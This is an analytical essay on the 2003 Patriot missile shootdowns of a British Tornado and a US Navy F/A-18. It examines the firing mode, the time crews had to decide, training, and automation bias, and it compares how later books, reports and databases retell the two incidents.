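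CSET's November 2024 report on automation bias drew a similar lesson from three case studies on Tesla's driver assistance, Boeing and Airbus cockpits, and the two air defence systems. It attributes the contrast between the Army and the Navy to doctrine, training, certification and other choices, which can lead organisations to use the same technologies differently and to build in automation bias. It adds that efforts to reduce the bias can succeed but that mishaps remain possible.

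### Whether the two records support the comparison

The Navy's good record began after the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, almost a hundred times as many as the Patriot killed in the two shootdowns. Scharre treats the Vincennes and Patriot cases as opposites. He thinks the Patriot crews trusted the automation too much, while the Vincennes crew had too much information to handle and mistook the airliner for a fighter. He suggests that an automatic system with well-written rules would not have fired. If so, the Navy's experience doesn't show that more human control is always safer.

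In 2018 Scharre wrote that nearly 30 years had passed without another such incident. One occurred in December 2024, a month after CSET's report, when the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg mistakenly shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, according to US Central Command. Both aviators survived. The accident doesn't show that the two services are equally careful, but it happened during combat operations, where Scharre had expected peacetime success to be a poor guide to performance.

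Years without an accident are a poor measure of safety. Galluch's ships kept their automatic rules switched off most of the time, while the Patriots of 2003 had some of theirs on, with many coalition aircraft overhead. A fair comparison would use the number of mistakes per friendly aircraft within range during combat, which Scharre does not give for Aegis.

The equipment and crew size differ as well. Aegis lets its crew write detailed rules and has a watch team of 10 or 12 people, whereas Scharre describes three people in the Patriot's control station on the night the Tornado was shot down. It's hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the Navy's habits and how much from the equipment and crew size.

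Some of the Navy's advantages would also be hard for the Army to copy. Hawley told Scharre that Aegis crews use their system at sea every day and learn from it, while deployed Patriot crews mostly watch their screens. He added that the Army judges Patriot commanders by how many trained crews they have ready, which discourages demanding training. Hawley's account supports CSET's view that organisations matter, but suggests that a new training manual would not be enough to change them.

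### Faults that begin in procurement

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Ding (2024) argues that both accident theories start their explanations too late. His four cases include the Vincennes and the 2003 Patriot shootdowns. He thinks the causes can go back decades, to a procurement system that often hands software development to contractors and gives the people who will use the weapon little say. This fits the Patriot, whose automatic mode inherited its logic from Safeguard, a weapon designed for a very different war. It could also explain part of the contrast with Aegis, whose crews write their own rules and so have a say long after the contractor has finished.

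The most recent proposal along these lines is *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. It lists the Patriot and Aegis among weapons that have had autonomous functions for decades. The group calls brittleness, a machine's inability to handle situations outside its design, an "upstream" design problem rather than the operators' problem. It wants certification before the government awards a contract, because it thinks the conditions for human oversight are largely set once a system is fielded.

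Certification at that stage might have exposed the Patriot's misclassifications when they were cheaper to fix. But the weapon's later history doesn't support the claim that fielding determines so much. The standby rule, the line of batteries along the highway and the crews' training all came after the Army had bought the system, and they affected what oversight was possible on the night White died as much as the software did.

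### Testing, training and limits on use

Other think tanks draw more general lessons from the 2003 shootdowns. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites them to argue that AI may reduce human error but will also introduce new kinds of mistakes, which governments need to understand before they buy and oversee weapons that use it.

Scharre wants more realistic testing, better training and a culture in which crews take an active part in the weapon's decisions. He expects some failures anyway, so he also wants to limit the harm they can do. He would keep a person in the decision to fire wherever time allows, and would accept fully autonomous weapons only if the military need was very great. He does not reject automatic defences, which at least 30 countries had in 2016, but he notes that people on the spot can physically switch them off.

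Scharre's model is C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases. Its computer sets no-fire zones around friendly aircraft, and a person also checks each target. Engineers designed it after 2003, and Scharre finds the double safeguard understandable given the Patriot's record, though he cites no evidence that the shootdowns prompted it. A similar zone might have saved White, whom other American forces had identified as friendly, but would have been less likely to save the Tornado, which was not answering IFF queries.

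The Tornado shootdown also raises a problem for his suggestion that it might be reasonable to let uncrewed vehicles use limited force in self-defence when they lose contact with their controllers. The battery that shot down the Tornado had a crew to make the decision, but it was poorly connected and the crew believed they were defending themselves.

Much of this thinking also appears in Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. Its stated aim is to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. It defines these as harm to people or things that operators "did not intend to be the targets", and both shootdowns would meet that definition. Scharre also divides risk into the probability of a failure and its consequences. But he led the group that drafted the directive, so the shared language is not evidence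 that the Patriot cases shaped the policy.

The directive requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't specify what level is appropriate for a crew that sees a missile symbol on the screen and has one minute to decide. It also requires a special senior review for new autonomous weapons but exempts some human-supervised ones, including those that defend staffed bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. That exemption appears to cover much of what the Patriot does.

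## Whether the machine or the crew decided to fire

That exemption assumes that somebody is supervising the weapon and can stop it. How much the crews did in 2003 depends partly on the firing mode. In a popular short account, Patriots in automatic mode shot down both aircraft. StrategyPage, a military news site, published an early version less than two months after the invasion began. Its *Air Defense* (2003) explained that an aircraft at a certain height and speed can look like a missile to the Patriot. If the crew have set the system to automatic, it then "promptly fires" without spending a few seconds on an IFF query.

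At least one part of this account is wrong for the Tornado, since according to the Ministry of Defence the battery did query the aircraft and got no reply. The rest needs to be checked separately for each shootdown, because the evidence that the machine fired by itself is much stronger for the F/A-18.

### Who fired at the Tornado

The Ministry of Defence wrote that "the Patriot crew launched the missile". The American Forces Press Service quoted Central Command's finding that the crew "fired in perceived self-defense". Neither statement specifies the firing mode, but read literally, both describe semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise a launch.

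The RAF board's finding that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew "had delayed firing" also fits that reading. A crew can delay by doing nothing in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the missile launches unless the crew stops it. Had the system been in automatic mode, the board would probably have written about a failure to stop the launch.

Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), dated the day before the British summary came out, also describe the tactical control officer deciding whether to fire and the assistant firing. The operator had both an engage button and an override. The slides took the crew's roles from a newspaper interview, so they are evidence of ordinary practice, not of what happened that night.

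Later writers have also described a human decision. An article on The Cove called the tactical control officer the "engagement authority" and said this officer had only the system's recommendation to go on. McCarthy likewise described the crew as responsible for identifying targets and deciding whether to engage them. But McCarthy took his sequence of events from the Ministry's summary, and the article on The Cove follows that summary closely, so neither provides independent evidence.

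The best reason for doubt comes from Hawley, who had read documents from the boards of inquiry and talked to the investigators. He never stated which mode the battery that hit the Tornado was in, but in 2017 he wrote that commanders put launchers on standby after the first shootdown so that the system could "remain" in automatic mode, which implies that it was already in that mode. He also told his director that both shootdowns had been likely ever since the Army first switched to automatic mode and assumed nothing else needed to change.

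Hawley and the Ministry may both be right, because the Patriot can be on automatic for some kinds of target and not others. According to Hawley, the batteries were in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode" on 2 April. Scharre wrote that after the Tornado's loss, commanders ordered semi-automatic mode for anti-radiation missiles and kept automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The battery in Kuwait could therefore have been on automatic for ballistic missiles on 22 March and still have needed an operator's approval to fire at an anti-radiation missile, which the Tornado resembled.

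Scharre's detail also supports the opposite conclusion. Commanders would have had little reason to order semi-automatic mode for anti-radiation missiles if every battery was already using it. Some batteries probably weren't, and this may have been one of them.

The official wording doesn't rule that out, because people write loosely about who fired. In his essay, Hawley explains that the missiles launched automatically at the F/A-18, but in the same passage he writes that the crew "shot at what the system initially determined was a tactical ballistic missile." A civil servant in London could have described an automatic launch the same way.

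The crew's actions while they waited are better evidence than the verb. In Scharre's account, the lieutenant asked other Patriot units by radio whether they saw the missile, and then decided to fire. By this account, even if her battery was in automatic mode, she considered the target and let the engagement happen, so it would be wrong to say the launch involved no human choice.

She was badly informed, but she had time to choose, and the public record contains no direct evidence that the machine fired at the Tornado by itself.

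Before the war, Riggs watched soldiers in a battalion operations centre at a camp in Kuwait concentrating on the symbol of an incoming ballistic missile. A Raytheon employee threw open the door and yelled, "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. The warning makes most sense if somebody still had to act before the Patriot could launch a missile, though commanders may have changed the settings once Iraq began firing.

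### Three meanings of "autonomous"

Some of the confusion about the Tornado comes from the word "autonomous" in the British summary. The RAF board listed "autonomous Patriot battery operation" as a contributory factor, meaning that the battery was operating without its full links to headquarters. Flight International (2004) reported that the system "was operating in autonomous mode, as its communications suite was still in transit", which ties the term to the missing communications equipment. McCarthy used the same phrase and defined it in brackets as having no external data link.

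A later article about MEADS, a planned air defence system, gave a less clear explanation. FlightGlobal (2004) wrote that the missing equipment restricted the battery to autonomous mode and that "This resulted in the system incorrectly classifying the Tornado". Readers who know the debate on autonomous weapons could take this to mean that a machine had picked the wrong target on its own.

The board instead traced the misclassification to the broad criteria and the missing IFF reply. Isolation mainly kept the crew from seeing that the computer was wrong. It may also have indirectly affected the classification, since the board thought poor links might have made it harder for the battery to get its Mode 1 codes. But losing a data link does not move a Patriot from semi-automatic to automatic mode.

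SpaceNews used "autonomous" in a third way when it reported the Defense Science Board's findings. It wrote that most Patriot operations were autonomous and that operators had learned to trust the software. MIT Technology Review quoted the board itself as calling the operating protocol "largely automatic". That phrase can describe a battery in either firing mode, because the computer detects, tracks and classifies targets in both.

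MIT Technology Review also wrote that the 40 American batteries "were set to function with a high degree of automation", which sounds more like a description of the system's actual setting. Stronger evidence comes from the board's recommendation, quoted by Hawley, that the Patriot move towards "man-in-the-loop" operation and away from "a fully automated philosophy". The board's members evidently thought that the usual way of working left people too little to do. But they were describing a whole force over a month of war, so their criticism can't establish how a particular battery was set on a particular night.

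The orders "weapons free" and the stricter "weapons tight" concern what a crew may shoot at and on whose authority. A battery could be under either order in either firing mode. The battalion that Riggs accompanied was on "weapons free", which he took to mean that it could launch without approval from above. According to The Cove, the battery that hit the Tornado was on "weapons tight".

### The order to bring launchers to ready

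For the F/A-18, Hawley gave the explanation that Central Command had left out. After the Tornado's loss, commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target before the system could engage it. Automatic mode had few points where they could add one, so they put the launchers on standby, because launchers can't fire in that state.

Keeping the launchers on standby was attractive because a single order could restore the full speed of automatic mode. In semi-automatic mode, crews would have had to authorise each shot during an attack that might last only minutes.

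Bringing a launcher to ready is normally a preparation, and someone still has to decide whether to fire. If the system is in automatic mode and already holds a hostile track, the same order is the last step before a launch. The tactical director was at the battalion command centre, while the automatic setting was at the batteries. When he said "Bring your launchers to ready", the first available launcher fired. Hawley wrote that the order was "tantamount to an order to engage", but that the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement.

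On this account, the computer chose the target and when to launch, and a person removed the last barrier without meaning to fire. Nobody at a console made the final decision that semi-automatic mode requires. A Raytheon spokesman told SpaceNews that the Defense Science Board's report confirmed that the system had performed as designed. He may have been right about the launch itself, since automatic mode is meant to fire at a hostile track as soon as a launcher becomes available.

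The director might well have ordered a launch a few seconds later anyway. By then the batteries and the command centre had all accepted the track as a missile. The automatic launch removed the time in which somebody could have changed their mind. According to Riggs, the missiles left before anyone could check the target's flight data.

Riggs reported the main part of this mechanism 13 years before Hawley's essay. His unnamed sources told him that the order to bring the launchers up to operate "cocked the gun" for an automated launch of two missiles. Riggs and Hawley disagree about what the track was, so Hawley probably did not just repeat the television story. Their accounts may still share an origin, because the Army's investigators presumably questioned some of the same soldiers who talked to Riggs or his sources.

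The standby rule and the claim that the officer meant only to prepare both depend on Hawley's account, and Riggs mentioned neither. Scharre later described the standby rule, but after corresponding with Hawley. Hawley gave no source for the officer's intention, and an officer facing a reprimand would have had good reason to describe his order that way. The mistake is also believable, because someone who meant only to get ready would choose the words he used.

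Riggs also described an incident from the following day. Echo Battery's screens displayed 15 ballistic missiles at once, and the battery had lost contact with the command centre. It had the authority to shoot, but its officers didn't trust the system and took no action. With launchers ready and the system in automatic mode, the battery would have fired without any action by the crew. If Riggs's sources were right, the launchers were back on standby or the battery was in semi-automatic mode, and either would have let the crew decide whether to fire.

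### An order to fire or an order to prepare

Central Command's summary, as The Washington Post reported it, seems to contradict Hawley. The Post wrote that the command centre "then ordered that two missiles be launched". If that is accurate, a person decided to fire, and the only mistake was about the target.

But the Post was paraphrasing, and the summary's phrase was "launch status", which describes the launcher's state, much like Hawley's "ready" or Riggs's "operate". A reporter working on a Friday night could easily have read it as an order to launch, particularly since two missiles followed.

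NBC News also reported that soldiers had violated standard procedures involving the launch, a finding the Post's story omitted. Central Command's summary gave no more detail, so the nature of the violation is unknown. The finding could fit Hawley's account, because the standby rule was meant to make people check twice, and an order given without the second check would have defeated that purpose. It could equally fit a deliberate but unauthorised launch order.

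The best evidence for a deliberate order is Riggs's report that officers at Alpha Battery, which was tracking the other F/A-18, waited to examine the flight data "despite orders to launch". If the command centre was giving such orders that night, the Post's paraphrase may be right in substance. But Alpha may instead have received the same order about its launchers, which Riggs's sources called an order to launch because that was its effect. Alpha could then have held fire by leaving its launchers on standby. Riggs did not give Alpha's firing mode, so both explanations are possible.

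The reprimand that the Army board recommended favours Hawley's version. According to Hawley, the board faulted the tactical director for not terminating the engagement after launch. That criticism fits an officer who was supposed to be supervising an automatic system. If the board had concluded that he deliberately ordered two missiles fired at a friendly aircraft, it would more likely have faulted him for the order.

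The director would have had very little time to stop the engagement. NBC News reported that the missiles reached White in less than ten seconds, and White's father told CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* that it was probably over within four. In that time the director would have had to realise that missiles were in the air, see that the track was wrong and give the order to abort. These figures make Hawley's complaint about hindsight bias look fair, even though they reached the public through a grieving parent.

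An automatic launch is the more likely explanation for the F/A-18 shootdown, but the evidence that the director did not intend the launch is weaker.

### One minute or ten seconds

Writers also disagree about how long the crews had, giving figures from seconds to minutes. Cummings wrote in her 2004 paper on automation bias that operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. The other figures come from official reports and the press.

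| Time | Given by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Three minutes | The Cove | From the Tornado's classification to its destruction |
| About one minute | Ministry of Defence | The Tornado crew's decision whether to engage |
| Less than one minute | FlightGlobal | The same decision |
| Ten seconds | Cummings | An operator's chance to veto the computer |
| Less than ten seconds | Hawley, in 2007 | Decisions about ballistic missiles, with the Tornado as the example |
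| "Just seconds" | CBS News | An operator's chance to override the machine after a ballistic missile symbol appears |

The two longest figures measure different things, because the three minutes in The Cove include the missile's flight as well as the crew's decision. FlightGlobal put the engagement at a range of 25 km, which a missile averaging one kilometre a second would cover in 25 seconds. Adding the crew's minute gives about a minute and a half. The first IFF query and noticing the track could account for the rest, but The Cove cites no source for its total. The Times also reported that the crew had 60 seconds, which matches the British summary and probably came from it.

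In a passage on whether a new command post could keep up with an air battle, Hawley wrote that Patriot crews have very little time to decide about ballistic missiles, citing the Tornado shootdown as an example and giving a time of under ten seconds. But the Tornado had appeared as an anti-radiation missile, as he wrote on the first page of the same report. He may have meant the F/A-18, which did appear as a ballistic missile and which the system engaged within seconds.

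Hawley may also have meant that the crew used only ten seconds of the minute they had to decide, and he had seen documents that the public has not. That would be striking evidence of the habit of engaging early that the RAF board criticised. But his wording suggests the time available, and it is difficult to fit a radio call to other units, and their answers, into less than ten seconds. The board's figure of one minute is the better one for the Tornado, because the board was investigating this engagement and had statements from American witnesses, while Hawley mentioned it in passing.

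The time a writer says the crew had affects what readers think the crew were doing. The Ministry of Defence said the crew had a minute to decide whether to engage. Cummings and CBS News said they had a few seconds to stop a machine that would otherwise fire, which is possible only in automatic mode. A writer who says the Patriot crew had ten seconds to veto firing on the Tornado is therefore also assuming that the system was in automatic mode.

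The crew had only a minute to decide partly because of the computer's mistake. They hurried because they believed that a missile was coming straight at them. The aircraft was a Tornado on its way to land, and if the screen had shown it as unidentified, they could have waited. They also could not spend the whole minute on one target, since FlightGlobal reported that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks at the time.

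Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's former head of testing, told SpaceNews that operators could probably have more say in firing decisions without adding much time. His claim is more plausible for the Tornado shootdown, where the Patriot crew had time to ask other units what they saw, than for a launch that began when somebody readied a launcher.

### The records that would settle it

The full report of the RAF board may give the firing mode in the Tornado case in no more than a line, but the public has only a six-page summary. The American Board of Officers should have recorded the mode too. The battery's own data would be a better source still. McCarthy wrote that the battery had an embedded data recorder. If it was working, its data might show how the crew had set the system and whether anyone pressed the engage button.

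The F/A-18 case probably has no such recording. Riggs reported that none of the battalion's recorders was working, so the Army board's classified report is the most important missing document. The full text of Central Command's summary would clear up its account of the order, but only the Army's report is likely to contain the batteries' settings and the director's exact words. Even the investigators had to rely largely on the director's own account of what he meant by those words.

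## Whether the crews were inexperienced and trusted the machine too much

A complete log of every switch and button would not show why the crews thought a missile was coming. Later writers usually attribute this belief to inexperience or too much trust in the machine, and often to both. Each explanation combines several claims, and the evidence for a claim often comes from only one of the two shootdowns.

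### Where "inexperienced" came from

The day after the RAF board's findings came out, The Times wrote that the crew that shot down the Tornado "was inexperienced". Its story drew on a senior British defence official but did not attribute the word to him. The published findings don't call the crew inexperienced, and the Ministry of Defence said they were "fully trained".

The Register (2004), a British technology news site, reported on the day of publication that an inquiry had "painted a picture of inexperienced US troops, heavily reliant on technology to make decisions". The site put these words in quotation marks, and they sound like another reporter's description of the findings. A week later, The Register's *Patriot missile* quoted most of the same words and attributed them to a report by the defence minister, Caplin. The board's six-page summary has no such sentence.

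FlightGlobal referred to "newly trained operators" without giving a source. The phrase appears in the same sentence as a quotation from Central Command, so a reader could easily take it for an American finding. The American Forces Press Service story on Central Command's conclusions doesn't mention the crew's experience.

The press may still have been right. Scharre later described the officer who decided to fire as a 22-year-old second lieutenant, the lowest officer rank. But no public official document records how long anyone in that crew had served. The battery also had a little combat experience, since it had engaged a ballistic missile the day before, only days into the war.

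### Too little training, the wrong training or too little time in the job

A crew can lack training, have plenty of the wrong kind, or simply be new. More hours would help only in the first case.

The RAF board called the crew fully trained, while the US Army board wrote of crews "trained to such a limited standard". Both can be right if the crew had met a standard that was too low. According to Hawley, the US board wanted the Army to "re-look the level of expertise required" for such a lethal system. *Operation Iraqi Freedom*, an internal Army paper from September 2003, acknowledged more cautiously that training and interoperability problems "may have been a contributing factor" in friendly fire.

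The evidence that the crews had the wrong training is stronger and covers both shootdowns. The RAF board found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms. The Army's 2003 lessons-learned briefing, quoted in Government Executive, made a similar criticism of the whole force. It said that for 12 years the Army had trained tactical control officers to focus mainly on ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied".

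This makes inexperience a less convincing explanation, because an officer who had served all 12 years would have had the same gap. The Defense Science Board's remedy was also a different kind of practice, with "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises".

The best evidence on the F/A-18 case comes from Riggs. Soldiers and commanders in the battalion told him they had never seen false missile tracks before operating in Kuwait. Raytheon's trainer there said he could not get the system to reproduce the tracks for practice, so more time in the simulator would not have prepared anyone for them.

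A Patriot battery in Jordan had run into false tracks before the invasion. According to an internal Army report that Riggs quoted, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait, and sharing the battery's experience across the region could have reduced the problem. Riggs's battalion discovered the false tracks on its own, and one of its officers wrote daily reports on them and said the reports went to higher command.

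The claim that people had spent too little time in the job rests mainly on Hawley's criticism that the air defence branch tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. He did not say that anyone involved in either shootdown was new to the job, though the lieutenant in Scharre's account fits Hawley's description.

There is less evidence about the crew's experience in the F/A-18 case. Before the war, the brigade commander, Colonel Heidi Brown, told Riggs's team that Echo Battery was "a great battery" and that everyone wanted it to protect them, but a commander's praise of her soldiers to a television crew is weak evidence of their skill. The order that preceded the launch came from the battalion command centre, and there is no public record of how experienced the officer who issued it was.

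### Three reasons to accept a missile symbol

Showing that a crew trusted the machine too much is even harder than showing that it was inexperienced, because people can accept a machine's answer for different reasons. They may believe the display, follow rules for treating such a symbol, or be convinced by other units reporting the same thing. Only the first is clearly misplaced trust in automation, and only if the crew had a good reason to doubt the display or a practical way to check it.

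| Explanation | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The crew believed the display | Best supported, though it is unclear what else they could have checked | They believed this track after doubting many others |
| The crew obeyed the rules | They complied, but the rules did not require them to fire | Central Command found a violation of launch procedures |
| Matching reports persuaded them | No known report matched | Central Command's own account supports this |

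In the Tornado case, British and American investigators both found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement. That is a good reason not to punish the crew, but it doesn't explain why they fired. The British summary says the rules "allowed" the battery to fire in self-defence, so a crew that waited another 30 seconds would also have complied. Doctrine, which taught crews to engage early, put more pressure on them to fire than the rules did.

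Following a procedure can be nearly the same as trusting a computer. The defence official told The Times that the crew had followed "a strict computerised procedure" for judging whether the target was hostile. If the computer's classification is one of the steps, a soldier who follows every step has also accepted the classification.

Nothing in the public record suggests that matching reports from other units persuaded the crew that shot down the Tornado. In Scharre's account, the lieutenant checked with other units, but none confirmed the apparent missile, perhaps because their radars couldn't detect it.

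The remaining question is whether the crew trusted the display too much, since the target's speed might have given them a reason to doubt it. Theodore Postol, an MIT critic of the Patriot, told The Register that the only anti-radiation missile in the region was the American HARM, which flies at about twice the speed of sound. He calculated that with a minute to go, a HARM would be at least 120,000 feet away, while a Tornado would be 50,000 to 70,000 feet away. He asked how the software could have confused the two, and one could also ask whether the crew looked at the speed.

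A slow track might not have exposed the error, though. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation weapons from around the world, including slow ones such as the Israeli Harpy. A crew that knew which weapons Iraq had might have found a slow one suspicious, but this crew had trained on generic threats. No public document records whether they checked the speed.

Postol also read the British summary as showing that the crew fired immediately and that their data recorder was off, but neither claim is in the summary. The board thought a delay would probably have saved the aircraft, which suggests the crew didn't use all the time they had, but it did not say how much they used.

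Automation bias is therefore a plausible explanation for the Tornado shootdown, but nobody has shown that it was the cause. The shootdown would be a clear case of automation bias if the crew had seen and ignored speed data or other evidence that contradicted the symbol.

### Why a sceptical battalion believed one track

The battalion that shot down Lieutenant White did not trust the Patriot system blindly. Riggs saw its commander, Lieutenant Colonel Joe Fischetti, confront a Raytheon representative about the false tracks and demand, "Tell me what's wrong!" When a neighbouring battery shot down the first Iraqi missile over Kuwait on 20 March, a soldier in a control station said he had at first wondered whether it was real. The day after White's death, Echo's officers also distrusted the missile symbols they saw and held their fire.

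The track on 2 April looked more convincing. According to Riggs's sources, it didn't resemble any false track they had seen before, and the symbol indicated that several batteries were tracking the same missile. The battalion had also heard intelligence briefings predicting heavy attacks with chemical warheads in the Karbala Gap, so people expected a missile there.

The Washington Post reported that Central Command gave a similar explanation in its summary, saying that matching reports from two batteries and the command centre had made everyone more confident.

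This reasoning would be sound if the reports had been independent. Suppose a crew starts by thinking the odds that such a track is a real missile are 1 to 10, and that a report is five times as likely when there is a missile as when there isn't. One report raises the probability to 33%. A second independent report raises it to 71%, and a third to 93%. But if all three reports have the same cause, the second and third add nothing, and the probability stays at 33%.

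The numbers are invented, but the reports on 2 April were almost certainly not independent. The command centre was partly repeating what the first battery had told it, and both batteries used the same kind of radar and software. If neighbouring batteries picked up one another's radar signals, as Postol suspected, they may even have caused each other's false reports. John Pike of GlobalSecurity.org, a Washington research group, told Riggs that the Patriot was "a haunted house" because it had so many ghosts in the machine.

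The people involved treated agreement among Patriots as confirmation, which is a subtler mistake than trusting one screen without thinking. Telling them to be more sceptical might not have helped, because they already had doubts and dropped them when the reports matched. A report from a different kind of source, such as the radar aircraft that had identified White's flight as friendly, would have been more useful.

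Obedience to the rules is the weakest explanation here because, according to the summary quoted by NBC News, someone violated the procedures for obtaining launch status. If the missiles launched automatically, as seems likely, the crews' beliefs also explain less than in the Tornado case. Those beliefs explain why an officer wanted the launchers ready, but perhaps nobody decided to fire.

### The words "without question"

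The strongest statement of the trust explanation is that the Army taught its crews to trust the Patriot "without question". That phrase comes from Hawley's 2007 report and does not appear in the British summary.

According to the RAF board's summary, Patriot crews "are trained to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Hawley wrote that the Patriot's organisational culture emphasised "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Both sentences list the same three ideas in the same order, so they probably have a common origin. But the British sentence is about training, while Hawley was describing a culture he thought had taken hold after the 1991 Gulf War.

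Hawley quoted the sentence without a reference. According to a note on the previous page, "several terms" quoted without a reference come from the classified board of inquiry reports. This sentence may well be one of them, but some unreferenced quotations may come from elsewhere.

Even if it is, the longer wording could come from an American report or from the unpublished part of the British one. Hawley's team read documents from more than one board, and the RAF board had recommended that the American boards receive its full report. The wording could also be a slogan that Hawley had heard around Fort Bliss.

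The Defense Science Board's public wording is closer to the milder version. MIT Technology Review quoted the board as saying that operators "were trained to trust the system's software". Two official bodies therefore support the claim that the Army taught trust, but the claim that it taught unquestioning trust comes from Hawley. A writer who quotes the longer version should attribute it to him, not the RAF.

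The difference matters because "without question" describes crews who never check, which doesn't fit what is known of these crews. The crew that shot down the Tornado sent an IFF query and, by Scharre's account, called other units. Echo's officers refused to fire on 3 April. The Army may have urged crews to trust the system without question, but they did not always do so.

Some in the Army seem to have thought early on that crews relied too much on automation. Government Executive reported that the 2003 briefing recommended operating the systems manually rather than on automatic. But the line it quoted was "Every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units", which in Army usage could refer to batteries cut off from headquarters. Without the briefing itself, it's hard to know whether the advice was to trust the machine less or to improve radio links.

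### How strong the evidence for automation bias is

Hawley's team had good access, but their study was a weak test of whether the crews' trust in the machine caused the shootdowns. It was retrospective, it relied on classified reports that outsiders can't check, and the team published no interviews with the crews who fired.

It also had no comparison group. The whole branch, including Alpha Battery, which held its fire on the night White died, shared the training and culture that Hawley criticised. A shared habit can make mistakes more likely everywhere, but it can't by itself explain why one crew fired and another waited. To explain that, researchers would need to know how often crews saw a wrong missile symbol and did not fire.

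Riggs reported hundreds of false missile tracks. If there were 200 and Patriots fired at two, then 99% of the false tracks did not lead to a launch, which would be unlikely if the crews never questioned the machine.

The figure overstates how skeptical the crews were, though. Many of the tracks appeared before the war, when an attack was less likely, and others may have vanished in seconds or pointed at empty desert. Later, launchers on standby could not have fired whatever the crew believed. Still, a study that begins with two mistaken launches will miss every occasion when a crew doubted the machine and held fire.

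The best support from the Army's own work comes from the later software test, where Hawley saw errors like those of 2003. He also saw a lot of what he called "re-scripting", in which test planners restricted or scripted events to work around crews who weren't performing well enough. The errors appeared even in this easier test, so a more realistic one might have produced more. But re-scripting also makes the results harder to interpret, because nobody knows how the same crews would have behaved without it.

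Riggs's sources said that false tracks continued to appear in exercises at Fort Bliss after the war. This is evidence about the machine, and it would show misplaced trust only if crews fired at false tracks when they had good reason not to.

Experiments can show when people trust a machine too much, because researchers control what it recommends and know the right answer. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft, with help from either a human or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most.

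This gives some support to Hawley's view that shallow familiarity is dangerous and expertise helps. Patriot crews in 2003 knew their routines well but had learned little about how the system failed, so they loosely resemble the group that relied on AI too much. However, the participants were members of the public answering a survey. They lacked years of drill and had no reason to think a wrong answer would get them killed.

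A closer test would put trained crews in a Patriot simulator and give them the same aircraft on the same flight path. Half the crews would see it displayed as a missile and half as an unknown object, and both groups could check its speed. If crews who saw the missile symbol fired much more often and rarely checked the speed, that would be strong evidence of automation bias. The Army could not easily have run such a test with the false tracks of early 2003, since Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce them.

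## What later accounts left out or changed

The Army's reports are classified, so most people who write about autonomous weapons know the 2003 shootdowns from other people's retellings. These can depart from the public record by leaving out a detail for brevity, merging the Tornado and F/A-18 shootdowns into one story, or changing a fact. Leaving things out is normal in a book that gives the Patriot a few sentences, and is an error only when the author's argument depends on the missing detail.

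The table below compares nine texts. "Altered" means the text departs from better evidence, and "not checked" does not imply an omission. The last row covers two entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI. *Incident 444* is on the Tornado and *Incident 445* is on the F/A-18.

| Text | IFF faults | Missing radio links | Firing mode | Decision time | False track | Launcher order | Third incident |
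|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cummings, 2004 | Not checked | Not checked | Present, as a veto | Altered to ten seconds | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Singer, 2009 | Absent | Absent | Present, as a veto | Altered to a few seconds | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Scharre, 2016 | Present | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Present | Not checked | Not checked |
| Hawley, 2017 | Absent | Absent | Present for the F/A-18 | Absent | Present | Present | Absent |
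| Scharre, 2018 | Present | Not checked | Present | Not checked | Present | Present | Not checked |
| Bode and Watts, 2021 | Present | Present | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Brookings, 2022 | Altered | Present | Altered for the F/A-18 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Altered |
| CSET, 2024 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
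| AI Incident Database | Absent | Absent | Altered for the F/A-18 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

### Which omissions matter

Singer's omissions do the most damage to his argument. He wrote that the crews had a few seconds to decide and were unwilling to use their veto. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, sent an IFF query, and got no answer because the aircraft's equipment had failed. They also lacked the links that might have shown them what was in the sky. These details make it seem more likely that the crew had found no reason to challenge the computer than that they were afraid to.

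Singer also wrote that the system mistook both aircraft for Iraqi rockets, although the Tornado appeared as an anti-radiation missile. This simplification matters little, since either symbol meant an incoming weapon. Giving a single decision time for both shootdowns is more misleading, because the two cases differed.

Cummings's incorrect figure of ten seconds makes her argument look weaker than it was. She used the cases to illustrate automation bias, which is easier to show when people have time to check the machine but don't, so a crew with a minute is a better example than a crew with ten seconds.

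Hawley's 2017 essay leaves out the Tornado's IFF fault and the battery's missing links, but it is a mostly personal history of the Patriot's automation. He called misuse of automation "a major contributor" to the shootdowns, not the only one, so the omission does not undermine his argument. It would matter to someone using the essay to estimate how many lives better training would have saved, because they would not learn that a working IFF set would also have saved the Tornado.

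Bode and Watts omit the RAF board's finding on routes and airspace, which is important because it is evidence for limits on where and when a state uses a weapon. They rank such limits below control at the console.

CSET's argument is about the doctrine and training of whole services. It depends less than the others on what happened in a particular minute.

Other changes don't affect arguments about automation. The EurAsian Times' *U.S. Loses Three F-15 Jets in a Single Day* counts three dead fighter pilots, though one of the three was a navigator.

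A change of emphasis can mislead readers more than a wrong fact can. The Times opened its 2004 story with the correct figure, saying the crew had 60 seconds to decide, but the next sentence called it a "split-second decision," a phrase that is easier to remember.

### What the batteries were tracking near Karbala

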